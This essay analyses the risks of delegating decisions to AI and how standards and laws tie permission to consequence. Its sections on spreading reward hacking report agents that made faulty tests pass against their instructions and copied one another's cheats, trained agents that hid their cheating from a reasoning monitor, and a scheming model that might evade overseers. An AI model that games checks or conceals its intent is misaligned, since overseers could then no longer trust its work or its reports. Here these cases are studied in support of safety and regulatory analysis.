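Christiano himself described how a low-stakes world could go badly wrong. In his example, there are so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. Each decision matters little, but if people can't understand what the AI systems are doing, things can still gradually deteriorate.

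His earlier essay *What failure looks like* (2019) gives an example from policing, where reported crime is easy to measure but crime prevention is not. Automated law enforcement optimised to minimise complaints and make the public feel safe would eventually do so by hiding its failures and suppressing complaints. The figures would look good throughout, so people might never all agree that something had gone wrong. This is a forecast, and Christiano expects that for a while people would spot such problems and improve the measures.

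The bound doesn't protect against this, because it assumes that developers can score each decision by its true value. If they score it by a stand-in, training reduces the shortfall on the stand-in. A renewal system trained on patients' complaints would have the same problem on a small scale. Patients complain about refusals but mostly not about needless renewals, so training would push the system towards approving everything.

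### Corrections that come too late

On a Saturday in December 2025, a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation first, a precaution that had worked in smaller outages. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many requests came at once that a backlog formed, and the delays added to the congestion. Waymo paused the service and then began updating the whole fleet, but the update will only help in future outages.

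People also have to remain able to make corrections. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that once people had delegated work to a vast number of AI systems, they would eventually be unable to undo the changes, partly because they would have no other options. This can happen even if the AI doesn't resist. A clinic that has dismissed the staff who handled renewals can't simply switch the system off when it finds a fault.

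### Copies that fail together

Suppose each of 100 driverless cars has a 1-in-1,000 chance of stalling on a given evening. If they stall independently, a car stalls about once every ten days, and the chance that all 100 stall on the same evening is 1 in 10³⁰⁰. If they stall only when a shared server crashes, and the server has a 1-in-1,000 chance of crashing each evening, all 100 stall together about once every three years. The average number of stalls per car is the same in both cases, so the failure rate alone can't distinguish them.

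On 31 March 2026, police in Wuhan, China, began receiving reports of driverless taxis stuck in the middle of roads. Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026) put the number at 100 or more. Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that some passengers were stranded in fast-moving traffic and that China suspended new robotaxi licences.

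Christiano's bound can cover copies of a system if k counts the decisions of all the copies. If a correction takes an hour, one copy that makes a decision every minute has k = 60, and 10,000 copies have k = 600,000. The value of ρ may rise too, because a stalled car that would be only a nuisance on its own might block the last route open to an ambulance if 99 others have already stalled.

Different language models also tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both answered a question wrongly, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies.

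Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, explain why adding more agents doesn't cure this. Suppose N trading agents each deviate from the ideal response with variance σ², a measure of scatter, and that their deviations have an average correlation of c. The variance of the average deviation is then

(1 − c)σ²/N + cσ².

The first term shrinks as N grows and the second doesn't. When Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios, σ² was 0.021 and the second term was 0.010. Ten independent agents would have cut the variance to about 0.002, but no number of correlated agents could bring it below 0.010. In a simulated market, agreement between the models helped as long as their information was good, because they pushed prices towards the true value. When commentary told every agent that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors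 rose to five to seven times the baseline. The simulation had only three runs per condition, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

It is debatable how much of this agreement shows real dependence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that two models which both pass the easy questions and fail the hard ones will agree more often than chance predicts, even if they are unrelated. This is a fair objection to claims about why models agree, but the reason hardly matters for delegation, because a hospital that uses one model to check another gains nothing on cases where both fail.

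The same reasoning applies to backups. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for AI insurance, notes that providers maintain several model families with different weaknesses, and that most application developers keep a backup from a second provider. A backup helps when a provider goes offline, but much less when both models would give the same wrong answer. In February, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still found only limited evidence of correlated failures among deployed agents.

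### Failures that spread

Agents can also fail together because they copy one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test, which every correct solution failed. Agents had instructions not to write code to get round the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

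Only 7% of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams with a shared record of submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A third of agents cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty and they had no example to follow. Vaid traced this largely to one sentence in their instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted.

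Catching cheats did not fully prevent other agents from cheating. An AI reviewer approved 1 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Warnings from an honest agent worked if they came early enough. After a warning about an unlabelled cheat, 20% of agents cheated, compared with 82% after the same warning about an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents with one planted cheater and no labels, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds.

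These results are limited because Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, ran most of them on a single OpenAI model, and used only programming problems. How much cheating spread also varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, none of 3,055 agents cheated.

Even so, an organisation that tested these agents one at a time would have measured a failure rate of 7% and then deployed teams in which one accepted cheat could lead nearly everyone to cheat. Tests need to include the other agents whose work a system can read, because those agents are part of the configured system. The experiments also weaken the premise about correction, since a bad piece of work can still influence other agents after it is rejected if they can see it.

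Some evidence comes from outside the laboratory. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes OpenAI agents using exploits that other agents had suggested. But the foundation considers it unclear how strongly this behavior spread, because the agents probably found their shared message board only when they were already looking for ways to cheat.

### Has anyone solved the low-stakes problem?

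One reader replied to Christiano's proposal that existing techniques are good enough to consider low-stakes alignment solved, though edge cases rule out anything close to a formal proof. Christiano had defined the problem so that a good training objective would be enough to solve it, so the reader concluded that researchers have also mostly solved the problem of finding good objectives.

The claim is plausible for work that people can easily judge, such as drafting emails, where developers can see mistakes and train them away. Claude's record in Vaid's experiments may be due to successful training, although Vaid did not test the cause.

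The difficulty is the training signal. Vaid's automatic check accepted code that broke the rules, so a developer who trained agents on its results would have taught them to cheat more. Penalties can also backfire. In 2025 work that Vaid cites, Bowen Baker and colleagues penalised agents when a monitor found signs of cheating in their written reasoning. Under strong training pressure, the agents kept cheating and hid their intention. Such retraining makes errors harder to notice but does not reduce their number.

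Another reply to Christiano raised a related problem. In a low-stakes setting, the model never has to generalize far to unfamiliar cases, but the training signal does, because something has to judge the new cases correctly. The optimistic reply offers no evidence about work that people cannot evaluate, which is where Christiano's slow decline would happen. The problem seems largely solved for some functions and open for the rest.

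### When one error is too many

Christiano had written about the opposite setting five years earlier. *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that people are unwilling to let it happen even once, such as a self-driving car speeding up to 65 mph in a residential area and hitting a pedestrian. A system that causes a catastrophe has failed, even if it performs well on average.

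Learning from error doesn't help when a mistake can't be undone. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem called "Heaven or Hell". An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. The agent can't tell which is which, and it can't reverse its choice. Most theories of learning avoid this problem by assuming that an agent can always make up for a mistake later, which isn't true of a car crash.

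The evidence therefore has to come before the system acts and concern worst cases. *Learning with catastrophes* proposes that a second program, the adversary, invent situations and try to provoke a catastrophe while a judge examines the results. Each catastrophe it provokes goes into the training data with a penalty, and the system is deployed only after the adversary has failed many times in a row. Searching every possible situation would be conclusive but impossibly slow. The adversary can try only some, so its failure may just mean that it wasn't capable enough to find a catastrophe. Christiano also noted that a powerful system might do something catastrophic that looks harmless to a human judge.

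The proposal assumes that some way of behaving is safe whatever happens. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that this is a strong assumption. If the judge considers only outcomes, an environment can always produce a bad one regardless of what the system does. The judge would instead have to assess whether the system's actions were knowably dangerous.

An agent can also learn without trying dangerous actions if it can ask a knowledgeable mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell proved that in general, an agent that asks its mentor less and less often is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They also proved that an agent can become safe and self-sufficient if how the mentor decides is simple enough to learn and similar cases call for similar actions. The 2025 paper extends this to agents that must also do useful work, but its guarantee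 weakens quickly as cases become more complicated. If it takes ten numbers to describe a case, cutting the guaranteed limit on the average shortfall to a tenth requires 10²² times as many decisions.

### How small risks add up

If each decision carries a chance p of disaster, the chance of at least one disaster in N decisions is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ:

| Chance per decision | 1,000 decisions | 100,000 decisions | 1 million decisions | 10 million decisions |
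|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.5% | 99.995% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 1 million | 0.1% | 9.5% | 63% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100 million | 0.001% | 0.1% | 1% | 9.5% |

To keep the total risk below 1% over a million decisions, each decision can carry a risk of at most about 1 in 100 million, which is very hard to establish by testing.

Steady improvement may not be enough either. Suppose the risk of disaster on the nth decision is 1/(99 + n), so it starts at 1% and keeps falling. By the 10,000th decision, it is down to about 0.01%, and the average so far is under 0.05%. Yet the chance of getting through all 10,000 decisions without a disaster is 99/10,099, or slightly less than 1%. Plaut, Zhu and Russell therefore require the *total* extra risk, compared with the mentor, to approach zero, whereas ordinary learning theory requires only the average shortfall to approach zero.

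Taleb and colleagues argue that repeated exposure to even a small risk makes disaster almost certain in time. That is true if the risk stays constant, but not if it falls fast enough. A risk that starts at 1% a year and halves every year adds up to just under 2%, however long the system runs. The table also doesn't apply when the danger is a single hidden flaw. If every copy of a model has the same 1-in-1,000 chance of failing together on a particular date, running more copies makes the disaster bigger but no more likely.

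### Ruin

Taleb and colleagues define a ruin problem as one with some chance of an irrecoverable loss. Suppose a firm can make a bet that doubles its money 99 times in 100 and otherwise loses all of it. On average, each bet nearly doubles the firm's money, but if the firm keeps betting, it has a more than 99% chance of going bankrupt within 500 bets.

Expected loss is enough to justify caution about some large harms without this argument. Parfit (1981), in *Correspondence*, allowed that it may be irrational to think about a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person, but observed that most people would not say this about a nuclear engineer with the same chance of killing a million. Expected loss explains the difference, since the engineer's risk amounts to one expected death. Ruin is a further problem because it ends the series of decisions over which gains and losses could average out.

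Taleb and colleagues would let precaution decide where ruin is possible, and weigh it against other considerations elsewhere. Taken literally, this would forbid almost everything, including leaving a function with tired human operators, because almost anything has some chance of contributing to a disaster. The argument is strong when the risk adds up to a substantial one across all the planned decisions and the alternative is less risky.

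People can also change the setting. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026), who work at the US Federal Reserve, prove in a mathematical model that when harm is irreversible, only steps taken beforehand reduce the risk, such as removing the system's power to perform the dangerous action. Monitoring cannot substitute for these steps. The result follows almost directly from their assumption that review cannot intercept such an action. That assumption fails for large transfers if a bank holds each one for an hour before it becomes final.

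Capping what one decision can do reduces ρ, and a slower rollout reduces the number of decisions made before anyone can correct a fault. If Knight Capital's software had enforced the firm's own $2 million limit, the losses that morning would probably not have ruined it. A system that can close the right reactor valve in an emergency can also close the wrong one, so such limits are much harder to devise for reactor valves.

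## Risk classes: how standards and laws tie permission to consequence

Regulators seldom have a trustworthy estimate of expected loss when a company asks to use a new system, so most of them sort functions into *risk classes*. A function's risk class is set by the consequence of failure and determines how much evidence or oversight the function needs. Aircraft and car engineers have used such classes for decades, and medical regulators and legislators are now writing them for AI.

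### Why evidence should rise with the stakes

The philosopher Richard Rudner gave the classic argument in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner argued that this decision depends on how bad a mistake would be. We should want much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

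The same reasoning gives a rule for permission. Let q be the probability that a system is unsafe for a function, L the loss if a regulator permits an unsafe system, and W the loss if the regulator withholds a safe one. Permission has the lower expected loss when q × L < (1 − q) × W, which rearranges to

q < W/(W + L).

If wrongly permitting the system is nine times as bad as wrongly withholding it, the regulator needs to be 90% sure the system is safe. If wrongly permitting it is 999 times as bad, the regulator needs to be 99.9% sure.

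Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, objected in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept hypotheses, because they can report a probability and leave the decision to whoever has to act. This seems better because one finding can inform many decisions with different stakes. For example, a model that misreads one drug name in a hundred is a minor annoyance in a search engine but a serious problem in a pharmacy. Rudner had anticipated the objection, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 3% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 3%, and must have judged the evidence for that to be good enough.

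Jeffrey's objection does little to weaken the case for risk classes, because a regulator has to grant or refuse permission. But it is a good reason to divide the work between testers, who can report a failure rate and its uncertainty, and the regulator, who sets the required level before seeing the results. A company that chose its own level afterwards could always find one that its system met.

### Aircraft: a limit for each severity

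Zamalloa-Chion (2025), in *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk*, collected numerical safety limits from many industries. The limits for failures of airliner systems, which come from US Federal Aviation Administration guidance, tie permission to consequence very directly:

| Severity | Typical effects | Highest allowed probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Passengers are uncomfortable, or the crew has slightly more work | 1 in 1,000 |
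| Major | Passengers are distressed and perhaps injured, or the crew has much more work | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A few people suffer serious or fatal injuries, or the crew can no longer work reliably | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many people die, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion |

Each step up in severity cuts the allowed probability by a factor of a hundred. Regulators derived the limit of one in a billion per flight hour for each catastrophic fault from accident records. Serious accidents had happened about once per million flight hours, and faults in aircraft systems caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators decided that new designs should do no worse, so they set a limit of one in ten million for all system faults together. They then assumed, arbitrarily by their own account, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic faults, and divided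 the limit equally among them.

Binding US and European rules for certifying airliners require catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable" and don't allow any single fault to cause one, however unlikely the fault is. The probability figures appear in official guidance on how a manufacturer can show that it complies.

Failure rates work best for parts that wear out or break at random. A software error recurs every time the conditions that trigger it arise, so engineers can't give it a failure rate as they can for a pump. Aviation standards therefore require more careful development as severity rises. Under DO-178C, the industry's software standard, a developer must meet 71 objectives if an error in the software could be catastrophic, 26 if its effects would be minor, and none if it would not affect safety. Many of these objectives involve tracing each piece of code back to a written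 requirement. Nobody can do this for the billions of learned numbers inside a language model, so a manufacturer that wanted to use one where an error could be catastrophic would need other evidence.

A risk class can also be wrong because the assumptions behind it are wrong. Boeing's 737 MAX airliner had an automatic system, MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. According to a 2019 report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, Boeing rated an unintended activation as "major" because it assumed that the pilots would recognise and correct the problem. Boeing therefore let the system rely on one sensor at a time, which a "catastrophic" rating would have ruled out. In 2018 and 2019, false readings from that sensor set off MCAS on two flights. The crews faced several alarms at once, which Boeing had not simulated when it tested its assumption. Both aircraft crashed, killing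 346 people.

### Cars: severity, exposure and controllability

The car industry's standard for electronic systems, ISO 26262, makes the assumption about human rescue explicit. Engineers rate each hazard on three scales:

- *Severity* runs from S1 (light injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries).
- *Exposure* runs from E1 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the fault would be dangerous. E4 means more than about 10% of driving time.
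- *Controllability* runs from C1 to C3. C1 means that at least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm, C2 at least 90%, and C3 fewer than that.

Adding the three numbers gives the class. A total of 10 gives class D, the strictest; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Each scale also has a zero, and a hazard that scores zero on any of them gets no class.

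A faulty steering aid might suddenly pull a car towards the next lane on a motorway. The result could be fatal (S3), and people often drive on motorways (E4). If nine drivers in ten could steer back in time (C2), the scores add up to 9 and the hazard is class C. A driverless car has nobody to steer back, so controllability becomes C3 and the same hazard moves to class D. According to Zamalloa-Chion's figures, the allowed rate of random hardware failures then falls from one in 10 million hours to one in 100 million.

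ISO 26262 has two weaknesses for judging AI. Its highest severity rating, S3, applies whether a fault kills one person or strikes every car in a fleet at once, so the risk class does not reflect copies failing together. The standard also covers only malfunctions, but a camera system can work as designed and still mistake a lorry for the sky. ISO 21448, a companion standard from 2022, covers such errors. Both standards are voluntary, although car makers often require suppliers to follow ISO 26262.

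### The FDA's two grids

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has proposed two grids, each with one axis for the consequence of an error and the other for how much depends on the AI.

The FDA published the earlier one in January 2025, in draft guidance for companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. One axis is *model influence*, or how much the AI's output contributes to a decision compared with other evidence. The other is *decision consequence*, or how bad a wrong decision would be. In one of the FDA's examples, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model alone decides whether each trial participant needs inpatient or outpatient monitoring after a dose. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model's risk is high. In another example, a camera system checks how full each vial of an injected drug is. A wrong volume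 could hurt patients, but the manufacturer also tests samples from every batch, so the model has less influence and needs less evidence. This guidance was still a draft as of August 2026, according to *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), an alert from the law firm Covington. FDA guidance normally doesn't bind companies even when final.

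The second grid, for medical devices that contain generative AI, comes from the FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper from August 2026. One axis measures how independently a function acts. According to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), this axis has four levels: giving information without directing action, giving information that directs action, acting under a clinician's supervision, and acting fully autonomously. A score for someone's future risk of heart disease is at the first level. The other axis measures the potential harm from relying on a wrong output, from limited to severe.

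Crowell & Moring and Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describe the FDA's examples, which fall on the grid roughly like this:

| Function | Independence | Consequence of a wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest hydrocortisone cream for poison ivy | Directs action | Limited |
| Advise whether chest pain needs emergency care | Directs action | Severe |
| Advise how to adjust a daily insulin dose | Directs action | Severe |
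| Prescribe antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat | Acts autonomously | Lower |
| Start clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke | Acts autonomously | Severe |

The AI only gives advice in both the poison ivy and chest pain cases, so they differ only in how serious the consequences could be. The antibiotics and stroke treatment cases also differ in this way. Clot-dissolving drugs can cause fatal bleeding, and the patient may be beyond help by the time anyone notices a mistake.

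*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) likens the two axes to the probability and severity of harm in ISO 14971, the standard for managing risk in medical devices. The likeness is only partial because, in the terms of Srivastava and Sah's formula, the grid covers P(H|F,A) and the severity of harm but leaves out P(F), the chance that the system errs. Leaving it out makes sense because the class determines how much testing a company must do, so the regulator has to assign the class before anyone knows the failure rate.

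The FDA describes several factors that could change a function's place on the grid. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) reports that advice counts as more directive as it becomes more specific or personal, even if it avoids words like "should", and that adding "talk to your doctor" may not change this. A long conversation can also drift from general information into instructions. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the risk of the same output may depend on whether the user is a patient or a professional, and a generalist or a specialist. Laboratory tests and measurements may rank higher than their modest role suggests, because people who rely on them often can't check the result.

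Judging the consequence of a wrong output means considering both missed problems and false alarms. A system that tells someone with a heart attack to stay at home does obvious harm. One that sends everybody with indigestion to hospital causes anxiety, wastes resources and eventually leads patients to ignore its advice.

The paper has no legal force. The FDA describes it as neither draft nor final guidance, and leaves open whether the agency would need new powers to act on it. Covington points out that the paper doesn't link regions of the grid to amounts of evidence or to the three classes of medical device in US law. The paper also proposes testing a device's competence much as medical boards test doctors, and replacing some testing before release with monitoring afterwards.

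The FDA had received more than 500 comments by the time of RAPS's *GenAI*, a report by a society of regulatory professionals. One came from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby whose members include device makers and AI developers. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the Chamber supports the two axes but complains that companies and reviewers have no consistent basis for placing a device on either. It also warns that, near a boundary, a slight difference in how a company describes its device could bring a much heavier burden, so companies would design around the boundary instead of reducing the risk.

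The Chamber's members would gain from lighter rules, but both points are fair. Worked examples would help with the first. The second applies to any scheme with classes. A regulator can reduce the problem by increasing requirements gradually within a class, but this makes the rules harder to apply.

### Legal categories in Europe and the United States

Legislators have mostly preferred lists to grids. Under the European Union's AI Act, an AI system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, which the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain. The first applies to AI that is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, if EU law requires an outside body to assess the product. This includes many medical devices. The second applies to uses listed in Annex III, which covers biometrics, critical infrastructure, education,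 employment, essential services such as credit and emergency care, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections.

The list covers some harms that an aircraft engineer would not count. Software that ranks job applicants is unlikely to injure anyone, but it is high-risk because it can unfairly keep people out of work. The list is also coarser than a grid, because legislators judged the danger of each kind of use once, in advance, and every high-risk system has broadly the same duties. These include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and an "appropriate" level of accuracy, though the Act sets no allowed failure rate.

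A system on the list can be exempt from the category if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or does preparatory work. The exemption applies only if the system poses no significant risk, and never if it profiles people. A provider that uses the exemption must still register the system in an EU database. According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026), EU legislators rejected a proposal to drop this requirement.

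Small differences in purpose can decide whether a system is classed as high-risk. In one example from the European Commission, a public authority uses AI to invite people to breast-cancer screening. If the system also checks who is eligible, it is high-risk. If it only identifies people who need preventive care, it generally falls outside the relevant entry on the list of high-risk uses.

A provider can't avoid the high-risk category just by adding a line to its terms of service. Under the Commission's draft, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses. Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare* adds that when several AI systems form one larger system, a single high-risk module can make the whole system high-risk.

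None of the high-risk duties apply yet. An amending regulation that took effect in July 2026 postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market when the rules start to apply are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The amending regulation also removed machinery from most of the high-risk rules and left it to separate machinery law.

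The delay was partly because nobody had written the technical standards that would give words like "appropriate" a practical meaning. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and their final version was expected by the end of the year, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026).

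The United States has no equivalent law for private companies, but it has a risk category for the federal government's own AI. An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office calls a use *high-impact* if the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators, provide human oversight and let people appeal. Agencies had a year to put these practices in place and must stop using systems that don't comply, unless a senior official grants a waiver. The memorandum has no direct authority over private hospitals or banks.

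A further scheme, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, sorts AI only by its authority. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it works with a person as part of a team, and at Level 3, it decides and acts with little or no supervision. A Level 1 system that advises a pilot during an engine fire could still contribute to a catastrophe, so the level can't replace a severity class. The agency uses both when it considers what evidence a developer should supply. In November 2025, it published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, which covers Levels 1 and 2 but does not bind manufacturers.

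### When nobody assigns a class

All these schemes work best for a function with a known purpose. A general-purpose model that staff use throughout a large company is much harder to classify, and its developer may not try to classify it.

Google DeepMind published a safety case in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. This one argued that the model was incapable of causing severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. Six outside reviewers spent about four person-months examining the argument and reported their findings in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026).

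The reviewers looked for an analysis that matched the rigour of the argument to the *criticality* of the hazard, which is roughly what a risk class measures. DeepMind had not provided one, so they made their own, using the three scales from ISO 26262. Severity was high by definition, since the safety case was about severe harm. Exposure could also be high, because DeepMind said the safety case applied to "internal deployment" without explaining whether this meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Chrome. Controllability was uncertain, because a scheming model might evade the people overseeing it. The reviewers concluded that this pointed towards high criticality, which would call for strong evidence and several independent safeguards.

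DeepMind also hadn't defined "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties from a single incident. By that standard, ordinary mistakes can cause severe harm without any scheming. One of their examples is the faulty CrowdStrike software update of July 2024, which crashed 8.5 million Windows computers.

The review criticizes the published argument and can't settle how carefully DeepMind worked. The company may have done the analysis privately, and the reviewers couldn't tell whether the safety case played any part in the decision to release the model. DeepMind also published more than most developers do, which made an outside review possible. Still, the exposure rating depended entirely on where staff would use the model. Searching old research papers and changing the code behind Android are different functions,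 and DeepMind could have put them in different classes even though the model is the same.

### Should the limits be numbers?

Aviation and many other industries set numerical limits, while the AI Act and the White House memorandum describe their requirements in words. Zamalloa-Chion's table includes a US limit of about one in 10,000 per year on the chance of damage to a reactor's core, and a limit of one in a million on the risk that a commercial space launch poses to any one member of the public. At the strictest level of IEC 61508, a general standard for safety equipment, a device that has to act less than once a year may fail on at most one demand in 10,000. A limit per demand suits the reactor's rarely needed steam valve better than a limit per hour.

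When risks are expressed as numbers, a regulator can add up the risks from many functions and compare the total with the risk that people already accept from other industries. A company's lawyers can interpret an "appropriate" level of accuracy to suit the company, which they can't do with a limit of one in a million. Numbers also make inconsistencies easier to see. Zamalloa-Chion observes that many people are comfortable with probabilities of human extinction far above the limits that protect individual lives.

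The main argument against them is that nobody can yet estimate the probability of a catastrophe caused by advanced AI with anything like the necessary precision. If a regulator demanded a very low number, developers would find a way to produce one. Zamalloa-Chion, who favours much more caution about AI, worries about this and doesn't want laboratories offering clever arguments that the chance of disaster is one in ten billion.

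Even experienced industries get such numbers wrong. The accidents at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima severely damaged the cores of five large power reactors. The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so severe core damage has occurred about once in 4,000 reactor-years, or two and a half times as often as the US limit would allow. The comparison is rough, because most of these reactors were not subject to the US limit and one tsunami accounts for three of the five. But the tsunami also shows why such estimates usually go wrong, which is that engineers can calculate the chance of two pumps failing separately far more accurately than the chance of one wave disabling both.

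Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024). A company would first set a numerical limit on acceptable risk. It would then identify the abilities that could push a model past that limit, such as giving substantial help to someone making a biological weapon, and base its day-to-day decisions mainly on tests for those abilities. This makes the value judgement explicit, even though nobody can measure the risk directly. The method's main weakness is that linking abilities to risk depends on expert judgement.

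The case for numerical limits is much stronger for many narrower functions. A renewal system that handles a million requests a year will produce enough errors for a regulator to estimate its failure rate and check whether it meets a limit on hospital admissions per million renewals. It seems reasonable to require numerical limits where there is enough experience to test them. Where there isn't, a regulator can rely on strict design rules, such as aviation's ban on any single fault that could cause a catastrophe, which regulators can apply without knowing how likely the fault is.

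### One function, three answers

Prescription renewal is a good borderline case, because most errors are mild but some could kill. Here is how two versions of the function would probably fare:

| Scheme | A doctor approves each renewal | The system renews alone |
|---|---|---|
| FDA discussion paper | Supervised action, with consequences that depend on the drug | Autonomous action, so higher risk for the same drug |
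| EU AI Act | High-risk if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment, which is likely | The same |
| US federal memorandum | High-impact if a federal agency uses it and its output is a principal basis for the decision | High-impact if a federal agency uses it |

The first difference between the schemes is how a doctor's supervision affects the classification. On the FDA's grid, supervision lowers the risk. In the EU, it probably doesn't change the category, since software that informs treatment decisions can be a medical device whether or not a doctor makes the final decision. Under the federal memorandum, the AI's output is still a principal basis for the decision if the doctor approves nearly everything after a glance, but it may not be if the doctor examines each patient's record independently.

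The standards and laws also differ in whose systems they cover. The same software would be high-impact in a hospital run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs but outside the memorandum in Utah's pilot, where a private company provides it. This difference reflects the limits of what the White House can order, not the danger to the patient.

The three schemes differ most in how much the choice of drugs matters. Utah's pilot excludes high-risk medications. If the state added warfarin, a blood thinner that can cause fatal bleeding at the wrong dose, the function would move much closer to the severe end of the FDA's grid, and a company would expect to need much more evidence for warfarin than for the other drugs. Under the AI Act, the system would stay in the high-risk category with the same duties, though EU device law might move it to a stricter class of device. The federal category wouldn't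 change either. The FDA's grid is the only one of the three without legal force, and the only one that clearly separates a system that renews blood-pressure tablets from one that also renews warfarin.

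## Core competence: what a system must show before it is given a function

A risk class determines how much evidence a regulator should demand, but not what the evidence should be about. It makes sense to check that a system can do the job at all before counting its errors over thousands of uses. *Competence* means having the abilities a function requires, including the ability to recognise cases the system cannot handle. People can easily confuse competence with knowledge, a high average score, or reliability.

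### What competence adds to knowledge and high scores

Metformin, a common diabetes drug, is dangerous for people whose kidneys work badly. Its US label rules it out when a standard measure of kidney function falls below 30. To renew a metformin prescription competently, a system must know this rule and also look for the patient's latest kidney test, notice if it is missing or three years old, and if so refer the patient to someone who can order a new one. An exam question that supplies the test result checks only whether the system knows the rule.

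*A Case for Competent AI Systems* (Karlapalem, 2023) illustrates the gap with a lawsuit about a motel guest who walked into a closed glass door at night. The guest knew how to avoid walking into doors but didn't see this one.

An incompetent system can also have a high average score. If 95% of renewal requests are sound, a system that approves every request without reading it will be right 95% of the time.

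An average score also doesn't show how errors are distributed. Suppose two systems each handle 90% of test cases correctly. System A always fails on the same tenth of cases, all involving kidney disease, while System B has a 10% chance of failing on any case. Rabanser and colleagues measure this difference by running each task several times. If p is the share of runs that succeed on a task, the task's consistency score is (2p − 1)², and the system's score is the average over all tasks. System A scores 1 because p is always 0 or 1. System B scores 0.8², or 0.64, and has only a 59% chance of getting the same case right five times in a row.

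The two systems need different remedies. If the clinic sends kidney patients to a doctor, system A becomes dependable for everyone else, so it is competent for a narrower function. Excluding a group of patients would not help with system B. Running B three times and taking the majority answer would raise its success rate to 97%, but only if its errors are independent. When Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times, they found that agents able to solve a task often failed it on another run. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

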